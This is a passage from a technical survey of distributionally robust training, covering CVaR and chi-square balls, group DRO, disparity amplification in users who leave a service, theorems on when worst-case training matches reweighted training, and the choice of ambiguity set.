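which is 9 for α = 0.1. No smaller radius would do for every such group. If the minority has no cases in common with anyone else, *r* is 10 on a tenth of the population and 0 on the rest, and the average is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. (The Cressie-Read formula puts a factor of ½ in front of the chi-square divergence, so the same two radii are 40.5 and 4.5 there.)

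The difference matters because a larger ball protects smaller groups. A ball of radius 81 contains every group with a share of at least 1 in 82, so a designer who wanted to protect a tenth of the users would also make the model guard against the worst 1.2% of cases. In practice, Hashimoto and colleagues mostly avoid choosing a radius. They use the dual formula, tune its threshold, and train the model to minimize the average squared excess of losses above it.

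Duchi and Namkoong tested this kind of protection on a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with up to 10% replaced by typed ones. The classifier had no information about which were which. Their ball had a radius of 50 with the factor of ½, just enough to cover any group of 1%. When typed digits made up 1% of the training data, worst-case training cut the error on them from 6.0% to 5.2%. The error on typed 9s, one of the hardest digits, fell from 10.7% to 5.8%, but the error on typed 6s didn't change. With 10% typed digits, the error on typed digits overall fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that the effects are "not always strong", and suggest that the typed digits may not be the worst case that the method prepares for.

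### Does the ball contain too much?

One objection is that a set wide enough to cover every small group also covers many distributions that no deployment will produce. Suppose 10% of users are a minority with a loss of 1.0, another 10% belong to the majority but have a loss of 3.0 for unrelated reasons, and everyone else has a loss of 0.1. The worst-case loss over a ball of radius 9 is 3.0. This is a valid but loose upper bound on the minority's loss, and training will concentrate on the high-loss members of the majority. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this situation and say the bound is tight only when losses within each group are similar.

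Choosing a different set is part of the answer. A chi-square ball of radius 9 lets the adversary make a one-in-10,000 case about 300 times as common, but shifting entirely to a group that makes up a tenth of the training distribution can make a case at most ten times as common. CVaR with α = 0.1 imposes that same limit, so its set contains only subpopulations with a share of at least a tenth. If the designer has no idea which groups matter, it is hard to call any of these subpopulations implausible, including the unlucky tenth in the example.

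But some of these subpopulations have high losses only by chance. The worst tenth may consist largely of cases whose outcomes nobody could have predicted. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) therefore restricts the adversary to reweighting inputs. In one example, a straight line is fitted to data that don't follow one, and some of the outcomes are noisy. An adversary that can pick input-outcome pairs mostly picks points where the noise happened to be large. If it can pick only inputs, it must accept every outcome that goes with them, so it picks inputs where the average loss is high. Restricting the adversary this way also means that the guarantee covers only covariate shift.

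Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, limit the adversary in another way, by making it a second model that assigns the weights using only each example's features and label. In their experiments a linear adversary worked best. It can raise the weight of a recognizable region of the data, such as positive cases with low values of some feature, but it can't pick out scattered individual errors. They compared this with Hashimoto and colleagues' method on three datasets, removing race and sex from the training data and using them only to measure the results. The table gives each model's AUC on the group where it did worst.

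| Dataset | Average-loss training | Hashimoto's method | Hashimoto's method, tuned for overall AUC | Adversary limited to recognizable regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

On two of the three datasets, the worst-off group did much worse under both versions of Hashimoto's method than under ordinary average-loss training. Lahoti and colleagues blame noisy labels for the COMPAS result, since mislabelled examples have high losses. The limited adversary did slightly better than average-loss training on the other two datasets and slightly worse on COMPAS. These results show that lowering the upper bound on a hidden group's loss can leave that group worse off. Hashimoto and colleagues had warned against using their method for loans,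 criminality or admissions, because the minorities it implicitly protects may differ from groups with a history of discrimination.

### Users who leave

A model's errors can also change who uses it. If a speech recognizer works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them will stop using it, the company will collect less of their speech, and the next version may work even worse for them. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification. In their model, the expected number of users in group *k* changes from one round to the next according to

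$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\!\left(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\right)+b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's expected loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay (which falls as the loss rises), and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the company trains a new model on the users it now has.

Even a system that starts out perfectly fair can drift away from fairness. Take two groups of equal size, with one group's data at −1 and the other's at 1. The model is a single number θ, the loss is the squared distance from it, and a fraction $e^{-R}$ of users stay. Average-loss training chooses the mean, 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. For *K* equal groups with equal losses, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that such a balance is unstable if

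$$\rho_{\max}\!\left(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L^{\top}\right)>\frac{K\left(1-\nu(R)\right)}{-\nu'(R)}$$

The left side measures how much a small change in the groups' shares alters their losses once the model has adjusted. ∇*L* lists the slope of each group's loss at the current θ, *H* is the second derivative of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The slopes are 2 and −2 and the second derivative is 2, so the left side is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The right side is small when users are quick to leave. In this case it equals 2(1 − 1/*e*)/(1/*e*) = 2(*e* − 1), or about 3.4, which is less than 4, so the balance is unstable.

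To see why, suppose that in one round chance makes one group 1% larger than usual and the other 1% smaller. The mean moves by 0.01 towards the larger group, whose loss drops to about 0.98, while the other's rises to about 1.02. The larger group therefore keeps about 2% more of its members than before, and because it was already 1% larger, it has about 3% more returning users than usual. Returning users are only 37% of the next round's total (the rest are newcomers), so the imbalance in that round is about 1.1%. While the imbalance is small, it grows by about a tenth per round, and eventually the model settles on the mean of one group.

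Worst-case training with a wide enough set would leave θ at 0, because the larger of the two losses is smallest there, whatever the groups' sizes. Both groups would then keep 37% of their users, and the 1% imbalance would shrink to 0.37% in the next round.

With absolute distance as the loss, average-loss training is even less stable. The median minimizes this loss, and it jumps all the way to whichever group is even slightly larger. Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function can stabilize the balance in that case. They also simulated a classifier for two groups that each began with 1,000 users and similar accuracy. With average-loss training, accuracy for whichever group fell behind dropped sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs, while with worst-case training it stayed at about 80%.

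Hashimoto and colleagues also prove a conditional guarantee for the general model. Suppose newcomers divide evenly between two groups, each group always keeps less than 90% of its members per round, and the designer wants both groups to stay above a fifth of all users. If both start above a fifth, and the total number of users is no higher than the arrivals could sustain at 90% retention, then both stay above a fifth as long as each keeps at least 75% of its members every round. Worst-case training helps by lowering the upper bound on each group's loss, but it can't ensure that the bound is low enough for 75% retention. The researchers concede that the condition is hard to check in practice.

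### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea with people. They built ten autocomplete systems that predicted the next word from the previous one. The training data came from 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard-American English. The share of African-American English was 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%, and for each share they trained one system to minimize average loss and one to minimize worst-case loss.

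Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then retyped ten tweets from one of the two dialects using an on-screen keyboard and one of the systems. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Hashimoto and colleagues collected 50 responses for each combination of system and dialect, or 1,000 in all. They used these to estimate satisfaction and retention at every possible mix of dialects, and then simulated how the user base would change over time.

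In the simulation, worst-case training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention fell only slightly for the majority. This is good evidence that the method can make an autocomplete system more useful for text in a minority dialect. It is much weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because nobody actually left. Retention was measured with a survey question, and the workers represented a group by copying its tweets, regardless of their own dialect. Their comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss didn't quite measure what they cared about.

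Later work on the loop is mostly theory and simulation. According to *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024), most earlier studies of long-term fairness assume that retention depends on the model. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the retention gap between groups widens faster if the model also changes the data of the people who stay. The simulation in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) comes closest to a new test of the remedy. Its population is 80% majority and 20% minority, there are no group labels, and deploying the model changes the data it encounters. More robust training narrowed the accuracy gap between the groups but lowered overall accuracy.

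If the loop occurs in a real service, the company might not notice. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can rise as badly served users leave, because the model works for the users who remain. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in a speech recognizer whose new data all come from native speakers because non-native speakers have abandoned it.

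Leaving may be less harmful when users can switch to another service. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) treats Hashimoto and colleagues' setting as the special case with only one service. When there are several, each group can shift towards the services that work better for it, and those services then retrain on its data. A group that disappears from one company's user base may therefore be getting better service from another.

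## The case that worst-case training returns nearly the same model

Worst-case training can make a model safer than average-loss training would only if it produces a different model. Three groups of mathematical results suggest that it often doesn't, or that ordinary training on suitably weighted data would do just as well. The groups rest on different assumptions, so a way around one may not work for the others.

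### When every mistake counts the same

In the earlier collapsed-lung example, four out of five cases have drains. Model A misses 12% of cases overall and model B misses 15%, so average-loss training selects A. Group DRO selects B, because A does much worse on the films without drains.

CVaR with α = 0.2 is not as protective, even though the films without drains are exactly a fifth of the cases, because its adversary reweights individual films. Every miss has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, so the adversary multiplies the weight of every miss by five, whether or not there is a drain. The worst-case error is 5 × 12% = 60% for A and 5 × 15% = 75% for B. CVaR therefore ranks A above B too, although A misses 40% of the untreated patients.

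*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, the CVaR of the 0-or-1 loss is the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 0.1, both models reach that maximum, so the objective scores them equally.

Hu and colleagues had already proved a similar result for *f*-divergence balls. Suppose the adversary gives different weights to different mistakes. Replacing those weights with their average leaves the weighted error unchanged, and it can't increase the divergence because *f* is convex. The same is true of the weights on correct answers. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, one for all the mistakes and one for everything else, and the worst-case error depends on the model only through its ordinary error rate *p*. For a chi-square ball of radius ρ (without the factor of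 ½), it works out as

$$p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}\quad\text{if } p<\frac{1}{1+\rho},\qquad\text{and } 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With a radius of 1, that is about 44% for A and 51% for B. Hu and colleagues proved that a model whose worst-case error is below 1 has a lower worst-case error than another model exactly when it has a lower ordinary error. So a designer who tunes a setting, such as the strength of a weight penalty, by worst-case error over the ball will choose the same value as one who tunes it by ordinary accuracy.

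The theorem applies only when the loss has two values and the classifier is deterministic. If a missed untreated lung counts for more than a missed treated one, the worst-case loss no longer depends on the error rate alone. Zhai and colleagues avoid the second condition by choosing among several models at random. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every case. Each model has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. If the system picks one of the five at random for each case, no case has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer, so the CVaR falls to 0.2. This spreads the risk more evenly across cases, but the system still gets 10% of them wrong on average.

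### A steeper loss during training

Hu and colleagues also studied the smoother losses that replace the 0-or-1 loss in training. They proved that, for a model with a single numerical output, any stationary point of the worst-case objective over the ball is also a stationary point of average-loss training with a steeper loss. (A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient is zero.)

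This is because the adversary's weight on an example depends only on that example's loss and never falls as the loss rises. Multiplying each example's gradient by its weight has the same effect as using a loss function that is steeper where the original loss is high.

Logistic loss with a KL ball gives a neat example. Let *m* be the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the KL adversary's weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\nu}$, where ν is the price of divergence in the dual formula. If ν happens to be 1, the weight is proportional to $1+e^{-m}$, and multiplying the slope by it gives

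$$-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}\times\left(1+e^{-m}\right)=-e^{-m},$$

which is the slope of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. Worst-case training with logistic loss has become average-loss training with exponential loss. For a mislabelled example with a margin of −5, the slope goes from about 1 to about 148.

Under mild conditions, the steeper loss still leads to the most accurate classifier for the training distribution, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good, because it makes the model sensitive to outliers without making its accuracy robust. In regression, where designers often use the same loss for training and evaluation, a steeper loss can make the model more robust, but the model is still sensitive to outliers.

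With a limited model the two kinds of training can still give quite different classifiers. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball of radius 0.5. Worst-case training over single examples raised the ordinary error rate on all eight, by between 0.1 and 5.6 percentage points. They then measured the error under the worst shift in class proportions that the same radius allows, and compared it with a third method whose adversary could only reweight whole classes. Four of the eight datasets show the range of results:

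| Dataset | Average-loss training | Worst case over single examples | Worst case over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Letters | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | 44.1% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Satellite images | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Reweighting whole classes usually helped a good deal, although it raised ordinary error on most of the datasets (from 14.3% to 19.3% on the letters dataset). The comparison favours the class-based method, since it trained for the shifts used in the test. But the result confirms that the theorem depends on the adversary's freedom to pick out individual mistakes. When Hu and colleagues measured the smooth training loss instead of errors, each method did best on its own objective, so the optimization had worked.

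These results don't contradict Duchi and Namkoong's experiment with typed digits, in which worst-case training over a ball reduced errors on a hidden group. Hu and colleagues' theorem concerns the error under the worst reweighting, but a steeper loss can still move errors away from one particular group.

### When the model fits every training example

The previous argument doesn't apply to group DRO, because its adversary can't separate the mistakes in a group from the correct answers. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) make an argument that does apply in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They consider every method that trains on a weighted sum of the example losses, even if the weights change at each step. This includes fixed weights, CVaR and group DRO.

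The simplest theorem covers linear models with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. If the inputs are linearly independent and a method drives the training error to zero, the final model depends on the starting point and the training data, but not on how the method weights the examples.

Suppose, for example, that a model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples. The first has input (1, 1, 0) and target 1, and the second has input (1, 0, 1) and target 0. With squared loss, the gradient for each example is its input multiplied by the current prediction error. Every update therefore adds a multiple of (1, 1, 0) and a multiple of (1, 0, 1) to the parameters, and reweighting the examples only changes the size of those multiples.

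After any number of steps, the parameters must have the form (*a* + *b*, *a*, *b*). Fitting both examples requires 2*a* + *b* = 1 and *a* + 2*b* = 0, which have one solution, *a* = 2/3 and *b* = −1/3. The model ends at (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) whether the second example has the same weight as the first or a hundred times as much. Other parameters also fit both examples, such as (0, 1, 0), but training can't reach them from zero because they don't have the required form.

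The general proof is the same argument with *n* examples. The updates stay in the *n*-dimensional space that the inputs span, and only one point in that space satisfies all *n* equations. Zhai and colleagues also show that the training error goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and every example's weight settles at a positive value.

They checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Average-loss training, training with fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and group DRO all drove the training loss to zero, and the differences between their parameters also shrank to zero. This small example illustrates the algebra but can't show how a practical network behaves.

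Zhai and colleagues extend the result to neural networks by using the fact that an extremely wide network can fit its data while its parameters barely change. Its output is then almost a linear function of the change in the parameters, with the gradient at the starting point replacing the input. The same subspace argument applies to those gradients. If both networks start from the same parameters and train for long enough, their predictions on any input of bounded size differ by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. The proof again needs each weight to settle at a positive value, which limits how it applies to CVaR because the adversary can keep switching examples off and on.

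Logistic loss needs a different argument, because it never reaches zero and the parameters keep growing. In the linear case, their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. That classifier doesn't depend on the weights on the training examples either. For wide networks, the growing parameters break the linear approximation, so the corresponding theorem covers only networks trained with a penalty on their parameters.

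### Why a weak penalty changes little

A penalty on the size of the parameters makes the weights on the examples matter again, because the model can no longer fit every example perfectly and the weights affect which errors training reduces most. To show how much they matter, the table gives the three-parameter model's prediction for the first example, whose target is 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the penalty is μ/2 times the sum of the squared parameters.

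| Penalty | First example has 10% of the weight | First example has 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| μ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

With the weak penalty, both versions nearly fit the data. Only one point in the subspace fits exactly, so any model there that nearly fits must be close to that point. Zhai and colleagues prove the corresponding result for wide networks with squared loss. If the final training error is below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalized average-loss training by at most a constant times √ε, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the network gets wider.

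On the six digits, a penalty of μ = 0.1 still led all three methods to the same parameters. With μ = 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the parameters differed. The theorem shows that a penalty too weak to hurt the fit to the training data can't make much difference, but it doesn't show that a strong penalty will help.

Experiments with ordinary networks mostly support this. Sagawa and colleagues found that when networks fit the training data almost completely, group DRO was hardly better than average-loss training for the worst group on two of three datasets. On the third it was much better, even though both models classified every training example correctly. We wouldn't expect this gap from the wide-network theorem, so networks of practical size and training length evidently don't always follow it.

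### Whether fixed weights could do the same job

A third argument is that even if worst-case training produces a useful model, average-loss training on the right mixture of data would produce it too. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proved an early version of this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Under certain regularity conditions, a model that minimizes the worst loss over several training environments is a stationary point of some weighted average of the losses in those environments.

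Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, removed some of those conditions and extended the result to local minima and to many infinite sets of distributions. For a finite set, their proof uses the gradient of each distribution's loss at the worst-case solution. If no weighted average of these gradients were zero, some direction would lower all the losses at once. Moving that way would lower the largest loss, so the solution would not be a minimum.

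The theorem has consequences for shifts beyond the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with an outcome *Y*, a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$. The cause has variance σ², *Y* equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance σ², and $X_2$ equals *Y* plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Average-loss training on equal amounts of data from each gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 15/16, or about 0.94. Worst-case training gives it 20/21, or about 0.95. If something sets $X_2$ to a million in deployment, both predictions will be wrong by more than 900,000. A predictor that uses only $X_1$ would be unaffected, but training on a mixture of the two environments never produces it.

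When the loss is convex, a stationary point is a global minimum, so training with fixed weights can produce the same model as worst-case training. Sagawa and colleagues prove this for worst-case problems in which the set of distributions and the set of models are both convex and compact. In the earlier example of choosing one number for everybody, average-loss training gave 1 and worst-case training gave 5. If the majority and the minority each have half the weight, average-loss training also gives 5.

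Sagawa and colleagues show that when losses are non-convex, as they usually are in deep learning, there may be no weights for which minimizing the weighted average loss gives the worst-case solution. Their counterexample has two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. At the worst-case solution, neither loss exceeds 0.6. But for any choice of weights, the weighted average is lowest at one of two other parameter values, where one of the losses is 1.0.

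Słowik and Bottou have a similar example with the losses

$$C_1(w)=\tanh(1+w)+\varepsilon w^2,\qquad C_2(w)=\tanh(1-w)+\varepsilon w^2,$$

where ε is tiny. The larger of the two is lowest at *w* = 0, where both are about 0.76. Their equal mixture does have a zero gradient there, as the theorem requires, but it is a local maximum. Average-loss training would move away from it. At *w* = 2, the average has fallen to about 0.12 while the larger loss has risen to nearly 1.

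Słowik and Bottou believe that this problem often disappears in overparameterized networks, because their losses tend to curve upwards or stay flat along the paths that training follows. They acknowledge that they would need more evidence to say this definitively.

Sagawa and colleagues note that even when suitable weights exist, they depend on the worst-case solution, so finding them means solving the dual of the worst-case problem. The usual shortcut is to give every group the same total weight. Suppose a model must make a single prediction for three equally large groups whose correct values are 0, 4 and 10. Equal weights give a prediction of 4.67, with a largest squared error of about 28.4. The worst-case solution is 5, which has a largest squared error of 25 and corresponds to weights of one half, zero and one half.

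The shortcut can fail badly in practice. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy at 64.8% with equal group weights, 66.4% with average-loss training and 77.7% with group DRO. But Słowik and Bottou cite unpublished work by David Lopez-Paz in which simple rebalancing of overparameterized networks helped the worst group as much as regularized group DRO did.

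The equivalence is a weak objection to worst-case training when nobody knows the right weights in advance, because worst-case training is one way to find them. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes DoReMi, a method that does this by running group DRO on a small language model to decide how much weight to give each source of text in pretraining.

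A better objection is the converse theorem, in which Słowik and Bottou prove that any local minimum of a weighted average of the distributions' losses is also a local minimum of some worst-case problem that subtracts a suitable constant from each loss. Calling a model "worst-case optimal" is therefore not very informative until the designer has justified those constants and the choice of distributions.

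### Where the theorems stop applying

Zhai and colleagues' theorems describe where training ends, and practical training often stops earlier. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples each of two and 10 each of the others. Under average-loss training, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but it only began to tell the two rare ones apart at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. (These results are for the training images.)

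They explain this with a simplified model in which the network can choose any internal representation for each example. The time the network takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to that distinction's strength in the label data. If common classes have *R* times as many examples as rare ones, the distinctions among the common classes are $\sqrt{R}$ times stronger. With *R* = 10, the network learns them about three times faster. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency remove this difference in speed, but training produces the same final network with or without them. The analysis covers fixed class weights and squared loss, so it supports stopping early more directly than choosing the weights adversarially.

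Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on some easier tasks, but they cite benchmarks with realistic shifts where it brought no significant improvement. They also suggest changing the loss. For linear classifiers, a loss that falls off as a power of the margin, instead of exponentially, makes the final model depend on the example weights even after it has fitted all the training data.

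The theorem doesn't apply when the training loss stays well above zero, as it does under strong regularization or when a model has too few parameters to fit its data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies the second case by retraining only a network's last layer, which has fewer parameters than there are examples and can't separate the classes perfectly. Weighting the examples still affects the result there, and the paper looks for the best weights. It also cites earlier work in which weighting had less effect on larger models.

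The extension to wide networks may be the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that the network's features hardly change during training. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) shows that when features do change, gradient-based training no longer ends at the solution with the smallest parameters, as it does in the linear case when training starts from zero. This removes the step that let Zhai and colleagues extend the linear result to wide networks, but it doesn't prove that reweighting matters when features change, since the paper doesn't study reweighting.

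Changing the ambiguity set answers some of these arguments but not others. Hu and colleagues' theorems don't apply when the set is built from known groups, but a network that fits every training example still has no group losses left to trade off. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore warns that group DRO can still produce a classifier about as biased as one trained on average loss. The subspace argument can fail when an adversary alters the inputs, because the altered inputs add directions that the original examples don't span.

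Training that uses each example only once is different, because the loss on each example is computed before the model can memorize it. The loss therefore measures performance on new data, and the adversary's weights keep responding to real differences between groups. Much of large language model pretraining is close to this. The loss also can't reach zero on new text, because several next words are often reasonable, and Sagawa and colleagues observe that trade-offs between losses arise naturally in generative models. Fine-tuning the same model for many passes over a few thousand examples can bring the training loss close to zero, which makes Zhai and colleagues' argument relevant again.

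## The view that the ambiguity set decides what generalizes

Worst-case training protects a model against the shifts in its ambiguity set but does not guarantee protection against others. A third position is therefore that the important decision is which set to use. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that no model can generalize to arbitrary new data, so the choice of set reflects the designer's assumptions about what the model will encounter.

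Suppose a hospital group trains an X-ray classifier on films from ten clinics, each supplying 10% of the data. Four things could then change. One clinic could grow until it supplies 40% of the films. A new clinic could join. Radiologists could adopt a new diagnostic standard that counts some faint shadows, previously considered healthy, as disease. Or a scanner could start to distort its films slightly. No commonly used ambiguity set fits all four changes well.

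### Sets that reweight the training data

In an *f*-divergence ball on input-output pairs, the adversary changes how often each pair of film and diagnosis occurs. When one clinic's share of the films grows from 10% to 40%, its films become four times as common and all the others two thirds as common. The chi-square divergence of that change, defined without the factor of ½, is 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × (1/3)² = 1, so a ball of radius 1 contains it. The ball can also contain part of a change in diagnostic standard. If radiologists called some faint shadows disease and others healthy in the training data, the adversary can give more weight to the ones they called disease.

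But the adversary can't use a film that is missing from the training data, however large the radius, because zero probability times any factor is still zero. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that with a finite training set the adversary can only reweight the exact examples in it. Even a film that differs from a training film by one pixel is outside the ambiguity set.

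In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, where the adversary can reweight only inputs, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong let it choose any subpopulation of inputs that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the training distribution. The worst-case loss is

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}_X\left[\max\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\eta,\,0\right)\right]\right\}$$

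This is the threshold formula for CVaR, except that it averages the loss over the possible outcomes for each input before computing the tail average.

Suppose half of the films are clear and half are blurry. The classifier is wrong on 2% of the clear ones and 20% of the blurry ones, and nothing else in a film shows whether the classifier will get it wrong. Errors make up 11% of all cases, so with $\alpha_0$ = 0.1, an adversary that picks film-diagnosis pairs can fill its tenth of the data entirely with errors, which makes the worst-case error 100%. An adversary that can pick only films does best by picking blurry ones, which makes the worst-case error 20%.

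Most inputs appear only once in the data, and the expected loss for each is hard to estimate from a single outcome. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the input, so they can use similar examples in place of repeated ones. When the inputs have many dimensions, their error bound shrinks very slowly as data is added. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data even in a favourable case, although the method did better in their experiments than the bound suggests.

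They also acknowledge that the relation between inputs and outcomes, which this set keeps fixed, often changes. For example, income may affect whether offenders reoffend and may differ between groups, but be missing from the data used for prediction. They offer an extension that bounds the effect of such unmeasured factors.

### Why mixtures only interpolate

The ambiguity set for group DRO contains every mixture of the labelled groups. If the groups are the ten clinics, the set includes any amount of growth by any of them, and the designer doesn't have to choose a radius. The set also doesn't assume that the relation between films and diagnoses stays fixed. If one clinic already uses a stricter standard, the adversary can move weight towards that clinic.

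Krueger and colleagues observe that this set has at most one direction of variation per group, however complicated the inputs are. That makes it much less conservative than a ball in which every film can change frequency separately. It also limits the set to interpolation. The probability of any event under a mixture is a weighted average of its probabilities in the groups:

$$Q(A)=\sum_g \lambda_g P_g(A),\qquad \lambda_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\lambda_g=1$$

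A probability in a mixture of groups can't be lower than the lowest group probability or higher than the highest. If the share of collapsed lungs with a drain ranges from 30% to 80% across the ten clinics, it also falls between 30% and 80% in every mixture of them. An emergency clinic where only 5% have a drain is therefore outside the ambiguity set.

### Sets that move examples

A Wasserstein ball can contain films that the training data lack. Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of moving probability from one distribution to another:

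$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\left[c(z,z')\right]$$

Here π is a plan that matches examples *z* drawn from *P* to examples *z′* drawn from *Q*, and *c* is the cost of moving *z* to *z′*. In a ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can move every film a distance of 0.1, or 1% of the films a distance of 10.

This set works well for slight distortion by a scanner, but not for a change in the mix of clinics. If films from the growing clinic are on average a distance *D* from the others, raising that clinic's share from 10% to 40% means moving 30% of the probability that far, which requires a ball of radius 0.3*D*. A ball that large also lets the adversary move every film in the dataset by 0.3*D*, which may be far more distortion than any working scanner would produce.

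Hu and colleagues showed that, with the 0-or-1 loss, *f*-divergence balls rank classifiers by their ordinary error rates. A Wasserstein ball can distinguish between classifiers with the same error rate, because it takes account of how close the correct answers are to becoming wrong. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, prove that for a small enough radius ε,

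$$\text{worst-case error}=\text{ordinary error}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}$$

where η is the smallest distance that any correctly classified example has to move before the classifier gets it wrong. Suppose a classifier makes five errors on 100 films and η is 2. With ε = 0.01, its worst-case error is 5.5%. For a classifier with the same five errors and η = 1, it is 6%. With a small radius, worst-case training therefore picks the classifier with the fewest errors and breaks ties in favour of the largest margin. With a larger radius, it maximizes the average margin over some fraction of the films closest to being misclassified, which is a form of CVaR.

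The cost function matters as much as the radius. Many versions assign an infinite cost to changing a label, so the adversary can't give the same film a new diagnosis, but the library that Liu and colleagues describe also allows label changes. Distance between images is a poor measure of medical difference. A brighter exposure changes every pixel without changing the diagnosis, while a small tumour may change only a few.

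### Hierarchical sets

Jo and colleagues combine mixtures with Wasserstein balls. Their set is

$$\mathcal{Q}=\left\{\sum_g\beta_g Q_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_g\beta_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\right\}$$

Each group is a combination of a label and another attribute. The adversary chooses any mixture of groups and can also move the examples within each group, but the examples keep their labels. $W_\infty$ limits the distance of each move instead of the average distance, so the adversary can't move a few examples very far by leaving the rest in place.

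They measure distance between images using the network's internal representations just before its last layer, instead of pixels. At each training step, the algorithm draws an example, shifts its representation in the direction that raises the loss, increases the weight of its group if the loss is high, and updates the network. The radius is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ for a group with $n_g$ examples, so a group of 100 gets ten times the radius of a group of 10,000.

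Jo and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets, changing the smallest group in each between training and testing. In a set of red and green handwritten digits, they rotated that group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds despite misleading backgrounds, the waterbirds pasted onto land backgrounds were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, the blond men wore glasses only in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

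| Dataset | Group DRO, no change | Hierarchical set, no change | Group DRO, smallest group changed | Hierarchical set, smallest group changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds (labels corrected in the unchanged data) | 94.1% | 95.1% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The larger set helped most when the group itself changed, as expected under the third position. But on CelebA, the hierarchical method still lost 18 percentage points when glasses were added. It is also hard to tell which images its set contains, because the distances depend on representations that change during training. The results show that this kind of training can help with a shift inside a group, but not that the rotated digits or the men with glasses were in the set.

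### Which sets contain which changes

The table uses the ten clinics again. It assumes that each ball has a suitable radius and that each group is a clinic. The hierarchical set also splits each clinic by diagnosis.

| Change | *f*-divergence ball on pairs | Reweighting of inputs only | Mixtures of groups | Wasserstein ball | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
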